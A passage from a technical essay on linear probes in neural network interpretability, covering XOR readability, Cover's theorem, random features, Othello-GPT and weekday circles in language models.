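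The same is true of any system with linear dynamics, in which a fixed matrix A turns each state into the next. The state after n steps is the original state multiplied by Aⁿ, so each of its quantities is a weighted sum of the original ones. Simulating the cart's motion from 3 m to 23 m in steps of a hundredth of a second takes 1,000 steps, but the probe needs only the row of A¹⁰⁰⁰ that gives the final position, which is (1, 10) for position and velocity. Training can find these weights from examples without anyone calculating the matrix. The method fails when the rule of motion changes along the way. If the cart bounces off a wall at 15 m without losing speed, it will be at 7 m after ten seconds, and no single pair of weights works both for carts that reach the wall and for carts that don't.

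Linear filters, which engineers use to estimate a quantity from a series of noisy readings, are also weighted sums. The Kalman filter, a standard method in navigation, gives the best estimate for linear motion with normally distributed noise. If an activation stores enough past readings, a linear probe can compute the same estimate.

A linear probe can also solve simultaneous equations. Suppose 1,000 sensors each measure a different, fixed mixture of 1,000 unknown quantities, and the network stores only the readings. If the mixtures determine the unknowns, the inverse of the mixing matrix gives each unknown as a weighted sum of the readings. Solving such a system from scratch by the usual method takes roughly 330 million multiplications, while a probe that has learned the right weights needs 1,000 for each unknown. Counting a probe's multiplications therefore underestimates what it can contribute,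 because training can do in advance any work that is the same for every input. This doesn't weaken the factoring argument, since every new number needs its own factorisation.

These examples matter for studies of arithmetic in language models. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) trains a separate linear probe for each layer, token position and variable in a multi-step problem. It treats high probe accuracy as a sign that the model has already computed the variable's value at that point. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) uses linear probes to look for carries and digits of the result. When a probe's accuracy on new problems is at or near 100%, the study concludes that the model has formed a clear and stable representation of that information at that layer.

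A linear probe can add two numbers even if the network hasn't. Suppose an activation stores two whole numbers, x and y, in one coordinate each. The probe can give each candidate answer k the score k(x + y) − k²/2, which is linear in x and y and is highest when k equals x + y. For 3 and 4, the candidate 7 scores 24.5, while 6 and 8 both score 24. If x and y are digits, a probe can also detect whether adding them produces a carry by checking whether x + y − 9.5 is positive.

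Unlike the carry, the last digit of the sum can't be computed by a linear probe from separate representations of x and y. If x and y can each be 0 or 5, the last digit is 0 when they are equal and 5 when they differ, which is XOR again. The proof with four inequalities still applies if the activation uses many coordinates for each number, as long as it is the sum of one vector that depends only on x and another that depends only on y. A linear probe that reliably finds the last digit is therefore evidence that the network has at least combined the two numbers nonlinearly. A probe that finds the carry is not necessarily evidence that the network has combined them, because the probe may be doing the addition itself. One way to check is to find the first layer where the probe succeeds. If the probe is doing the addition, this should be the first layer where both numbers are linearly decodable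 from the same activation.

### How many labels a linear probe can memorise

A probe can also fit its training examples without picking up any pattern in them. Thomas Cover's counting theorem, best known from a 1965 paper, gives the number of arbitrary labels that a linear boundary can fit. Cover had already presented the count in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), where he credited it to several earlier authors.

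The theorem starts with N points in D dimensions and boundaries that pass through the origin. Let C(N, D) be the number of ways of labelling the points "yes" or "no" that some such boundary can separate. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it by adding one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the old points remains separable with at least one label for the new point. Both labels work if some boundary that separates the old points passes exactly through the new one, because a tiny tilt then puts the new point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so this happens for C(N, D − 1) of the labellings. Hence

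C(N + 1, D) = C(N, D) + C(N, D − 1)

Applying this repeatedly shows that C(N, D) is twice the sum of the first D binomial coefficients in the row for N − 1. (The row for 3 is 1, 3, 3, 1.) A probe on d coordinates also has a constant, so its boundary doesn't have to pass through the origin. The constant acts like one more dimension, so D = d + 1. The points must be in general position, which for this kind of boundary means no three on a line in two dimensions, no four on a plane in three dimensions, and so on.

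The two-lock example has four points in two dimensions, so N = 4 and D = 3. The formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. The other two are XOR and its opposite.

With up to d + 1 points, the sum includes the whole row, so a linear probe can fit every possible labelling. With 2(d + 1) points, it includes exactly half the row, so the probe can fit half of all labellings. Mid-sized language models commonly have activations with 5,120 coordinates. A linear probe on such an activation can fit any labelling of 5,121 examples and half of all labellings of 10,242 examples. With 5% more examples than that, it can fit fewer than one in a million labellings.

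A perfect score on a few thousand training examples is therefore no evidence about the network. Cover also asked when the training examples determine the label of a new point. The label is ambiguous if some boundaries that fit all the examples put the point on the "yes" side and others put it on the "no" side. When every separable labelling is equally likely and d is large, nearly every new point is ambiguous until the number of examples reaches about twice the number of adjustable weights. Even with ten times as many examples as weights, about one new point in nine is still ambiguous. Real labels are easier to predict because examples with the same label tend to lie close together and training tends to put the boundary in the middle of the gap between the two groups, but Cover's analysis doesn't include either effect.

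A linear probe should be judged by its accuracy on new examples, and new sentences may not be new enough. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe did well on random word labels in new sentences because most of the words had already appeared in its training data.

Good accuracy on new examples rules out memorisation, but not inference by the probe. The probe that weighs clues about guards would do well on guards it had never seen, and the probe with weights 1 and 10 would be right about every cart that moves at a constant speed. Comparing the results with those of a probe trained on the network's input has the same weakness. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a study of a chess-playing network, makes this comparison to see what the network's computation adds. In the guard example, a linear probe on the raw pixels would probably do badly, because no fixed weighted sum of pixels can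 recognise a bag wherever it appears. The probe on the activations would do much better. The difference would show that the network had recognised the bag, but not that it had drawn any conclusion about the guard.

### Are weighted sums too shallow to count as inference?

A defender of linear probes could accept all these examples but reply that a single weighted sum is too simple to count as inference. They could say that the network did the difficult part when it recognised the bag or measured the velocity, and the probe only added up the results.

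Neuroscientists call much the same operation "reasoning". Zhang, Yin and Yang (2022), in *Evidence accumulation occurs locally in the parietal cortex*, trained two monkeys on what they call a probabilistic reasoning task. The monkeys saw six coloured shapes one after another and then chose between a red target and a green one. Each shape had a fixed weight and was evidence only about the target of its own colour. The red target brought a large reward with probability 10ˢ/(1 + 10ˢ), where S was the sum of the weights of the red shapes. This is the formula of a logistic probe with 10 in place of e. The task was not trivial for the monkeys, and one of them never learned the shapes with negative weights well. *Ensembles of Spiking Neurons with Noise Support Optimal Probabilistic Inference* also cites neurons that fire in proportion to a log likelihood ratio as a sign that the brain performs some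 form of probabilistic inference.

To decide whether a shape counted for or against the target on a particular side, the monkeys also had to compare its colour with the target's and reverse the sign of its weight if the colours differed. A linear probe can't do this, because checking whether two colours match is the negation of XOR. Zhang and colleagues treat this as the step that turns what the monkey sees into usable evidence, and they associate adding up the weights, which a linear probe can do, with forming the decision.

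The word we choose for a calculation doesn't settle whether a reporter should be allowed to do it. But if small calculations are allowed because they are harmless, linearity is a strange way to limit their size. It rules out a + b − 2ab, which takes only a few operations, but allows a linear probe on 5,120 coordinates to combine thousands of clues whose significance it learned entirely from its labels. The second calculation is larger, and its result can be much further from anything the network has stored.

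In a linear probe, each coordinate has the same effect on the score whatever the other coordinates are. For example, a large bag adds 1.10 to the log-odds whether or not the guard was supposed to be at work. A linear probe can't compute XOR from the state of two locks, because opening the front lock would have to raise the score if the back lock is closed and lower it if the back lock is open. Some other inferences also need such interactions, but many don't.

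Whether a linear probe can compute the XOR of two bits depends on how the network stores them. It can't if each bit has its own coordinate, but Kutluozen and colleagues point out that with enough random features, a linear probe can read almost any smooth function of the input.

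## Can a wide network make unused answers linearly readable?

A linear probe can't compute a XOR b from the two lock bits alone, but one extra coordinate can change this. Suppose the network also contains a ReLU unit with the output r = ReLU(a + b − 1), and nothing in the later layers reads this unit. It might be a leftover from early in training, or its weights might still have their random starting values. If r is part of the activation, a linear probe with the weights 1, 1 and −2 can answer the XOR question:

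| Front lock (a) | Back lock (b) | r | a + b − 2r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a constant of −0.5, the probe is right in all four cases. The third coordinate lifts one of the four points out of the plane, so D in Cover's formula is now 4. The number of separable labellings therefore rises from 14 to 2 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16, which covers all 16 possible labellings.

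This unit computes a AND b, but a unit with arbitrary weights works too. For example, ReLU(0.7a + 0.4b − 0.3) outputs 0 when both locks are closed, 0.4 when only the front lock is open, 0.1 when only the back lock is open, and 0.8 when both are open. If the unit just added the effects of the two locks, the last value would be 0.5. The difference of 0.3 is an interaction between a and b, which is enough for a linear probe to compute a XOR b as 3.67a + 1.67b − 6.67r, where r is now the output of this unit and the coefficients are rounded. Barring coincidences, a ReLU unit has such an interaction whenever it is active in some of the four cases and inactive in others.

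The probe's weight on the unit is −2 divided by the interaction. If the interaction were 0.003 instead of 0.3, the weight would be −667, and the probe would multiply any noise in the unit by the same factor. Noise can therefore make an answer unreadable in practice even when it is linearly available. A wide network makes the answer easier to read because the probe can average over many units.

### The random-features theorem

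In 2007 and 2008, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht turned this effect into a practical method. Training a layer of nonlinear units together with the weights that combine their outputs is a hard problem with many false optima. *Randomized Nonlinear Component Analysis* (2014) explains that Rahimi and Recht instead drew the weights inside the units at random and never changed them. They fitted only the final weighted sum, which is an ordinary least-squares problem. This made it possible to find nonlinear patterns in data sets too large for earlier techniques. Their work won the 2017 Test-of-Time Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, according to the survey *Random Features for Kernel Approximation* (2020).

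In plain words, if a layer has enough random nonlinear units, some weighted sum of their outputs comes close to almost any smooth function of the layer's input. Kutluozen and colleagues prove a version of this that applies directly to probes. Let ψ(x, ω) be the output of a unit with weights ω on the input x, and let K be a bound on its size. Suppose the quantity z that we want to read is an average over all possible units,

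z(x) = E[β(ω) ψ(x, ω)],

where β(ω) is the weight on each unit and the average of β² is at most R². Draw d units at random. If

d ≥ K²R² / (εδ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ there is a linear map from the d units to z with a mean squared error of at most ε.

The proof resembles the argument for why opinion polls work. Each sampled unit gets the weight β(ω)/d. For any input x, the weighted sum is an average of d independent draws with expected value z(x), so its expected squared error is at most K²R²/d. The probability that the squared error exceeds 1/δ times this bound is at most δ. With K = 1, R = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires 2,000 units. With R = 10 it requires 200,000, although such bounds usually overstate the number needed.

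The theorem doesn't assume that the network has learned anything about z or uses it. But R limits which functions a linear probe can read without such learning. R is small for functions that change gradually with the input and large for functions that depend on precise combinations of many inputs. *On the Approximation Properties of Random ReLU Features* (2018) studies which functions random ReLU units can approximate. Weighted sums of ReLU units can approximate any continuous function if the weights inside the units are well chosen, but units with random weights approximate some functions better than others.

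Whether a picture shows a diamond is a complicated function of its pixels, so a layer of random units on top of the pixels would probably not make the answer linearly readable. But if a trained network has already recognised the diamond, the guard and the bag, random units in the next layer could make many simple combinations of these facts readable.

This also makes the restriction to linear probes weaker than it looks. A linear probe on a layer of random units is equivalent to an MLP probe on the previous layer, with the MLP's hidden weights left at their random starting values. Someone who rejects the MLP probe because it can compute XOR would also have to reject the linear probe one layer later.

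### Forward and reverse prediction

Kutluozen and colleagues used a simulation to find out how wide a network has to be for this to matter. They drew two hidden numbers between −1 and 1, converted them into 256 cosine values with random frequencies, and fed only the cosines to a small ReLU network. Then they trained a linear probe to recover the two numbers from the network's activations. In an untrained network, the probe's R², which they call the forward R², rose with width and reached about 1 at about 100 units. By this measure, the untrained network did as well as one trained to recover the numbers.

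The cosines are themselves random features, so a linear probe could probably have read the two numbers directly from them, without the ReLU network. The simulation may therefore be better evidence that a random network preserves linear readability than that it creates it. In either case, a high forward R² is not evidence of learning.

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further measurements:

- Reverse R² is the share of the variation in the activations that a linear map can predict from the hidden quantities.
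- Spectral concentration asks whether the directions in which the activations vary most are linear functions of those quantities.
- Out-of-distribution generalisation asks whether a probe trained on one kind of input still works on another.

In the simulation, the untrained network's reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. With 1,024 units, a trained network reached a reverse R² of 0.99 if its training penalised large weights and 0.78 if it didn't, although both had a forward R² of 1.000. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that the penalty matters because reading a number from a direction with little variation takes large weights. Out-of-distribution tests separated the trained and untrained networks only at small and moderate widths.

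A high reverse R² means that the quantities account for much of what varies in the activations, which is different from the network using them. This is easy to check in the two-lock example. Suppose the four combinations of locks are equally common, and compare three networks whose activations contain a, b and a third coordinate:

| Third coordinate | Forward R² for a XOR b | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
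| ReLU(a + b − 1), which nothing reads | 1 | 0.09 |
| a XOR b, which triggers an alarm | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 × (a XOR b), which a later layer multiplies by ten to trigger an alarm | 1 | 0.005 |

The network with the lowest reverse R² computes the answer and acts on it. Kutluozen and colleagues present their measurements as necessary conditions for what they call a linear world model, in which the quantities dominate the activations. Low scores rule out such a model, but the network may still use the quantities.

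They also measured pretrained vision networks. For this they created SVG-World, a set of cartoon scenes in which four people and two animals stand at random positions. Each layout appears in two drawing styles, one underwater and one from the Wild West. These are the average results for the twelve position coordinates in one version of DINOv3, a network that learned from images without labels:

| Measurement | Pretrained | Untrained |
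|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation when the probe moves to the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

An untrained network can reach a forward R² of 0.66, though pretraining clearly adds something. The relative gap is much wider on the other measurements, where the pretrained network scores roughly five to ten times as high. Even the 0.91 is doubtful evidence of computation, because a linear probe on the raw pixels, shrunk to 32 by 32, reached 0.995. Each person and animal moves only within its own strip of the picture, so a fixed weighted sum of pixels can locate it.

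All six pretrained vision transformers had a higher reverse R² than untrained copies on SVG-World, and so did the two that Kutluozen and colleagues tested on celebrity photographs. But the best networks reached only about a third of the highest reverse R² possible given how their variation was distributed over directions. Among three sizes of DINOv3, the largest had the highest forward R² and the lowest reverse R². Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that pretrained networks lie between a random feature map and a linear world model.

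On simpler pictures, the untrained network sometimes scored higher than the pretrained one. With dSprites, a set of plain shapes on a plain background, DINOv3's reverse R² was 0.09 after pretraining and 0.61 without it. If position and size account for most of the variation in the pixels, a random network whose output stays close to its input scores well without having learned anything.

### What untrained networks can and can't offer a probe

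Untrained language models also contain readable information. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave the language model OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences and added a large vector to its activations on one of them. They then trained a linear probe to identify that sentence from the activation at the last token of the prompt. Before the language model had any training, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The model's random attention layers had carried a trace of the added vector forward to the last token.

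After the model had trained on 8.4 billion tokens, the probe reached 98.3%. When asked directly which sentence had changed, the model was right only 11.1% of the time, the rate for guessing among nine. By the end of its main training, it answered correctly 89.6% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the probe learned from 288 labelled trials and the model had none. It still shows that a probe can read a fact almost perfectly when the model can't report it. Rubin and colleagues add that even the model's later success doesn't show that it relies on the features the probe found.

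Untrained networks don't make everything readable. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, took small transformers with random weights and trained different parts of them. When they trained only the final linear map, which amounts to a linear probe on an untrained network, they got these results:

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adding two numbers modulo 199 | 0.4% |
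| Finding the value that belongs to a marker in a list | 17.7% |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 27.3% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 92.3% |

The first score is no better than guessing, although the linear map fitted 47.9% of its training examples. These transformers had 1,024 coordinates, so width alone was not enough to make the unused answers linearly readable.

When Zhong and Andreas also trained the vectors that represent the input tokens, leaving every layer in between random, accuracy rose to 100% on all four tasks. The random layers could do the necessary computation once the input was in a suitable form. The earlier layers of an ordinary network might put information into such a form, so that later units make an answer available even though training never shaped them to do so. Tests on completely untrained networks would not detect this effect.

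Such tests have become a common recommendation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which a brain scan of a dead fish appeared to show reactions to human emotions. It recommends running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network too. It also describes the use of linear decodability as evidence that a network computes a concept as a mismatch between the measurement and the claim. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), which tests whether models represent who did what to whom, builds the comparison into its score:

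(probe on the pretrained network − untrained baseline) / (fully trained network − untrained baseline)

If the three accuracy scores were 70, 40 and 80, for example, the result would be 0.75. This removes whatever a probe can read from a random network. It doesn't remove combinations that become readable only because training made their components available, so these would count as something the network had learned.

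### Alice, Bob and "not"

In 2024 the AI researcher Sam Marks set out to refute the idea that language models make XORs linearly readable without an obvious reason. Marks used LLaMA-2-13B, which has 5,120 coordinates per activation. Marks took statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and their negations, and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. The probe had to classify whether a statement began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both.

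A model has no obvious use for this XOR, yet a linear probe on the layer 14 activation at the final full stop predicted it almost perfectly on about 600 statements outside its training set. Marks found the same for random text followed by "true" or "false" and then by "banana" or "shed". The XOR also remained readable after Marks split the statements into negated and unnegated groups and subtracted each group's average activation, which left a linear probe unable to detect "not" itself.

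As a control, Marks shuffled the model's weights within each parameter matrix, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the overall distribution of the weights. "Alice" and "not" were still readable, because the same word always enters the network as the same vector. Their XOR was not. A probe for OR agrees with XOR in three of the four cases and so scores 75% when the cases are equally common, and no probe on the shuffled model did better. (Some of its probes even scored below 50%. The data set was small and contained each statement with its negation, which linked the training and test examples.)

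Others found weaker effects. In a preliminary experiment with a different model and a somewhat different setting, a researcher combined "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes had more than 90% accuracy on each feature, but at most 75% on their XOR. In Pythia-70m, a very small language model, probes for XOR exceeded 75% accuracy only in the last layer and at one stage of training.

No network could make every such combination readable. With 25 yes-or-no features there are more than 33 million subsets, and each has its own XOR, which is true when an odd number of the subset's features are true. A theorem by Jürgen Forster implies that a linear probe needs at least 2^(n/2) weights to read the XORs of all subsets of n features from the same activation without error. For n = 25 that is about 5,793, more than the 5,120 weights and one constant of a probe on LLaMA-2-13B. Marks tested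 XORs of pairs, which need far fewer weights.

### Rival explanations

The simplest explanation is that, by chance, some of the many nonlinear units the activations pass through may respond to combinations of features. The shuffled model seems to count against this, since it had just as many nonlinear units, but a simulation by another researcher suggests why shuffling might hide the effect. The simulation passed vectors of 1s and −1s through ten random ReLU blocks. XORs were linearly readable when the vector contained many copies of the same few features, but not when each coordinate was a separate feature.

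A likely reason is that with thousands of separate features, any two of them have very little influence on whether a unit is active, and the effects of the others obscure their interaction. Copies give the two features more influence. Trained models often represent the same feature redundantly, though perhaps not as much as in the simulation. Shuffling destroys this redundancy, so the control may rule out chance effects in a network without learned features but miss them in a network with learned features.

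Another explanation is interference. The same attention heads may help carry information about both "Alice" and "not". Each head has a fixed total of attention to distribute, so attending to "not" leaves less for "Alice". The vector for "Alice" would then differ slightly when "not" is present, and any consistent difference is an interaction that a probe can use. Units in the MLP blocks that respond to both features would have a similar effect. This explanation assumes only that the model shares components between tasks, so the XOR need not be useful to it.

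XORs might also be a by-product of useful computation. Marks gave the most weight to the explanation that the model computes many useful features that are slightly correlated with "Alice AND not", and that a probe could add up these weak signals. He thought even this would be surprising, because it requires many features with the right correlations, or a few with very little noise. Alternatively, the model may compute many combinations early because it will need some of them later, depending on the text. This could plausibly explain XORs with "not", since negation reverses the truth of a statement, but XORs with "banana" are harder to explain this way.

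*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) shows how such a by-product can arise in a small network. The network receives 100 yes-or-no inputs, of which only three are on at a time, and has one layer of ReLU units, usually 1,000 of them. Newgas trained it to compute AND for all 4,950 pairs of inputs. The trained network used every unit for every pair, rather than assigning a few units to each pair. Each unit gave each input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, in no apparent pattern.

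For any pair of inputs, this divides the units into four groups according to the signs of the two weights. With a constant of 0.05 and no other inputs on, their outputs are:

| First input | Second input | Both weights positive | Only the first positive | Only the second positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
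| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe can compute AND by adding the first and last groups, subtracting the two middle groups and multiplying the result by 4. It can compute XOR by multiplying the sum of the two middle groups by 6.67 and subtracting 13.33 times the last group. The network was never trained on XOR, but because the four columns are linearly independent, a linear probe can read every yes-or-no function of the two inputs.

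The other active inputs add noise, which the probe reduces by averaging over the units in each group. Newgas estimates that the variance of the error grows with the square of the number of active inputs and is inversely proportional to the number of units. Doubling the number of active inputs would therefore require four times as many units to keep the variance the same. When Newgas fixed the first layer at random weights and trained only the final linear map, the map combined the units in a similar way. This suggests that learning to compute AND improves the accuracy, but that random weights already make the combinations available. This is a toy model with separate, independent inputs, and language models may work differently.

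### Why probes can still generalise

Accidental XORs should cause trouble for probes. Suppose researchers train a probe to recognise a, but b is false in all their training examples. On these examples a XOR b always equals a, so a direction that carries a XOR b predicts the label just as well as one that carries a. When b is true, a XOR b is the opposite of a, so a probe that used only the XOR direction would give the wrong answer.

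To see how much this matters, write a as A, which is 1 for true and −1 for false, and write a XOR b as X in the same way. Let the activation contain A in one coordinate and sX in another, so that s measures how strong the XOR direction is. In training, the two classes lie at (1, s) and (−1, −s). The probe that separates them with the widest margin has the weights 1 and s, which gives

score = A + s²X

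In training, X equals A and the score is (1 + s²)A. When b is true, X equals −A and the score is (1 − s²)A. If s = 1, this score is always 0, so the probe does no better than chance. For true statements, if s = 0.5, the score falls from 1.25 to 0.75 but keeps the right sign. If s = 0.2, it falls only from 1.04 to 0.96.

Real probes often generalise reasonably well, which suggests that XOR directions are usually weak. Marks's data fit this. "Not" and "Alice" appeared in the first and third strongest directions of variation, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth direction on. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's. Probes trained on unnegated statements worked less well on negated ones, possibly because the model needs the interaction between negation and truth.

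Newgas offers a related reason why weak XOR directions do little harm to a probe trained to read something else. In the toy model, reading one of the inputs takes weights of at most 4 on the groups of units, compared with 13.33 for XOR. Probes are usually trained with a penalty on large weights, so when both the input and the XOR fit the examples, the probe tends to learn the input. A probe trained on labels that match the XOR can still use the weak directions.

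### Does an accidental answer count as knowledge?

On one view, a network doesn't know an answer that it never uses. Christiano and colleagues' informal sign of knowledge requires a feature to help the network with its own task, and the unused unit in the two-lock example doesn't. With that one unit, a linear probe can read all 16 yes-or-no functions of the two locks, including ones nobody would think to ask about. The probe's training labels determine that it reads XOR rather than one of the others. It would be odd to credit the network with 16 conclusions because of a leftover unit, and odder still to credit an untrained network with any. Checking whether a network uses an answer requires changing the relevant direction and observing whether the network's behaviour changes, because probe accuracy doesn't measure use.

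The opposing view is that knowledge depends on what is available, whether or not it is used. People know many things they have never needed, such as that a giraffe is taller than a teapot. If an answer is linearly readable, a single unit in the next layer could act on it without further computation. A feature that plays no role in the inputs researchers have tested might also matter for others. If a language model computes combinations early in case the text makes them relevant, an unused answer may just not have been needed yet.

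This is a reasonable account of what a network can use, but it doesn't easily explain why the limit should be linearity. The next layer usually contains an MLP block, which can compute XOR from a and b even without the extra unit. Availability to the next layer therefore gives no reason to treat the two probes differently. If it is enough for knowledge, the network knew all along whether the locks differed, and the MLP probe that we said was inferring the answer was only reading it out. If it isn't enough, the linear probe that reads the XOR from an unused unit is inferring too.

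Someone guarding the SmartVault may care more about whether the answer is right than whether the network "knows" it. Where the leftover unit makes a XOR b readable, the probe is right whenever the network is right about both locks, so in this case the accident is harmless. But random units also make other functions readable, including some that match what people would conclude from the video. For example, a linear probe can count a large bag as suspicious only when the guard is off duty if it reads a wider layer with units that mix the clues, but not if it reads a layer that stores each clue separately. A human simulator that needs such interactions may then be expressible as a linear probe.

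## Do networks use facts that linear probes cannot read?

Restricting reporters to linear probes doesn't exclude every bad reporter, because a linear probe can be a human simulator. The restriction may also exclude honest reporters. If a network uses a fact that no linear probe can read from its activations, an honest reporter for that fact has to be nonlinear.

The strong linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents every feature it uses as a direction in its activations. If this is true, networks don't use facts that linear probes cannot read. A single clear counterexample would refute it. The weak hypothesis is only that a network represents some features this way. Lee and colleagues, who credit the distinction to Lewis Smith, point out that the weak version is very hard to refute, because its defenders can say that a counterexample isn't one of the features it covers.

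A counterexample must be a fact that the network uses but that no linear probe on the activation can read. Lee and colleagues similarly separate whether a linear representation forms, which a probe can test, from whether the network uses it, which researchers can test only by changing the activation. They also want every claim to name the network, layer, feature and data, because a feature can be linear in one setting and not in another.

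### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, players capture the opponent's discs by trapping them between two of their own, which flips the trapped discs to the other colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network never saw a board or the rules. It still learned to continue new games with a legal move 99.99% of the time.

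Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Their linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, only slightly better than the 27% to 29% on an untrained copy of the network. An MLP probe was wrong on as few as 1.7% of squares, although on the untrained copy it did little better than a linear one. They also changed the network's activations until the MLP probe classified one square as a different colour, and the network's predictions mostly switched to moves that were legal on the altered board. They concluded that Othello-GPT had a nonlinear representation of the board and used it. Their results looked like strong evidence that a network can use facts that linear probes cannot read.

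Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, put the question in different terms. They asked whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"):

| Probe | Categories | Accuracy at the earliest layer | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
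| MLP | black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The 75% is about what a probe would score if it recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of every disc. Squares are empty about 53% of the time, so it would be right on 53% plus half of the other 47%, or 76.5%. The linear probe for black and white therefore seems to have read almost nothing about colour.

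The two-lock example explains why. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. Whether it is black is the XOR of "mine" and "white to move". A linear probe can't compute this from separate directions for ownership and turn, but an MLP probe can. The MLP probe that scored 98.7% probably computed the XOR itself, and Othello-GPT may never have computed the colour of any disc. Colour isn't needed to find the legal moves, which depend only on which discs are mine and which are yours.

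Othello-GPT also shows that a trained network doesn't make every XOR of its features linearly readable. Linear probes for one such XOR did about as well as guessing, even though the network's activations have 512 coordinates.

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network uses ownership by adding a direction to its activations that switched a disc from "yours" to "mine". The network's predicted moves then contained an average of 0.10 errors for the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the edit. The earlier method, which used the MLP probe, left 0.12. At any given moment, changing a disc's owner also changes its colour, so the earlier edits couldn't show which of the two the network represents. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which supports the ownership interpretation. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed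 the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so it may also have shortcuts that don't need the whole board.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board layout.

Othello-GPT is therefore not a counterexample to the strong hypothesis. The network uses ownership, which a linear probe can read, and there is no evidence that it uses colour. But the case also shows a risk of relying on linear probes, which can fail when people choose labels that describe the right fact in the wrong terms. Although there are few natural ways to describe an Othello disc, it took a second group of researchers to find the right one.

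### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the activations for the days of the week lie in order around a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They found similar circles for months. The paper's earlier title omitted "One-Dimensionally". The newer title is more accurate, because a feature can need more than one direction and still be linearly decodable.

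Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the activation's position on the circle from one day to another and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire activation from a question about the other day. The models therefore seem to use the circle for this task.

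No single direction gives a day's position on the circle, but a linear probe can still pick out any one day. Suppose the days are evenly spaced and a day at angle θ has the coordinates x = cos θ and y = sin θ. If Monday is at angle m, the probe for Monday is

score = x cos m + y sin m = cos(θ − m)

The probe's score is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and lower for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the rest. Seven such probes, one for each day, can identify every day. Engels and colleagues also used a linear map to locate the circle, with two outputs instead of one.

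Other questions about the day are harder, such as whether its number is odd, counting Monday as day 1 and Sunday as day 7. The odd-numbered days are Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday. A straight line through the circle can only separate a run of neighbouring days from the rest, so it classifies at most five of the seven days correctly. By Cover's formula, a line can separate 44 of the 128 possible labellings of seven points in a plane.

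This limit applies only to a probe restricted to the plane of the circle. The whole activation has thousands of coordinates, and the seven days may differ slightly in many of them. If their average activations span six dimensions, some linear probe can fit all 128 labellings, including "odd-numbered". None of these studies tested this, and there is no evidence that a language model uses the distinction between odd- and even-numbered days. The weekday circle shows that not every feature is a single direction, but it is not an example of a fact that linear probes cannot read.

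Lee and colleagues list a spiral, or helix, that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA3 8B use to represent numbers in two-digit addition. It combines a circle with a straight axis. A linear probe can read a number's approximate size from the axis. If the circle repeats every ten numbers, the probe can pick out each last digit from the circle, but it can't use the circle to separate odd numbers from even ones, because odd and even numbers alternate around it.

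Positions on a circle can also mislead. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" moved a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved the activation about as far as clock times did.

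Gupta and colleagues then asked the model to predict an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push outside the plane of the circle, along the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the model uses the time of day, but from a direction outside that plane. A probe for the time on the circle would have found a weak correlate that the model doesn't use. Gupta and colleagues also cite other work from 2026 in which a model represents a cyclic concept as a circle but doesn't calculate with it.

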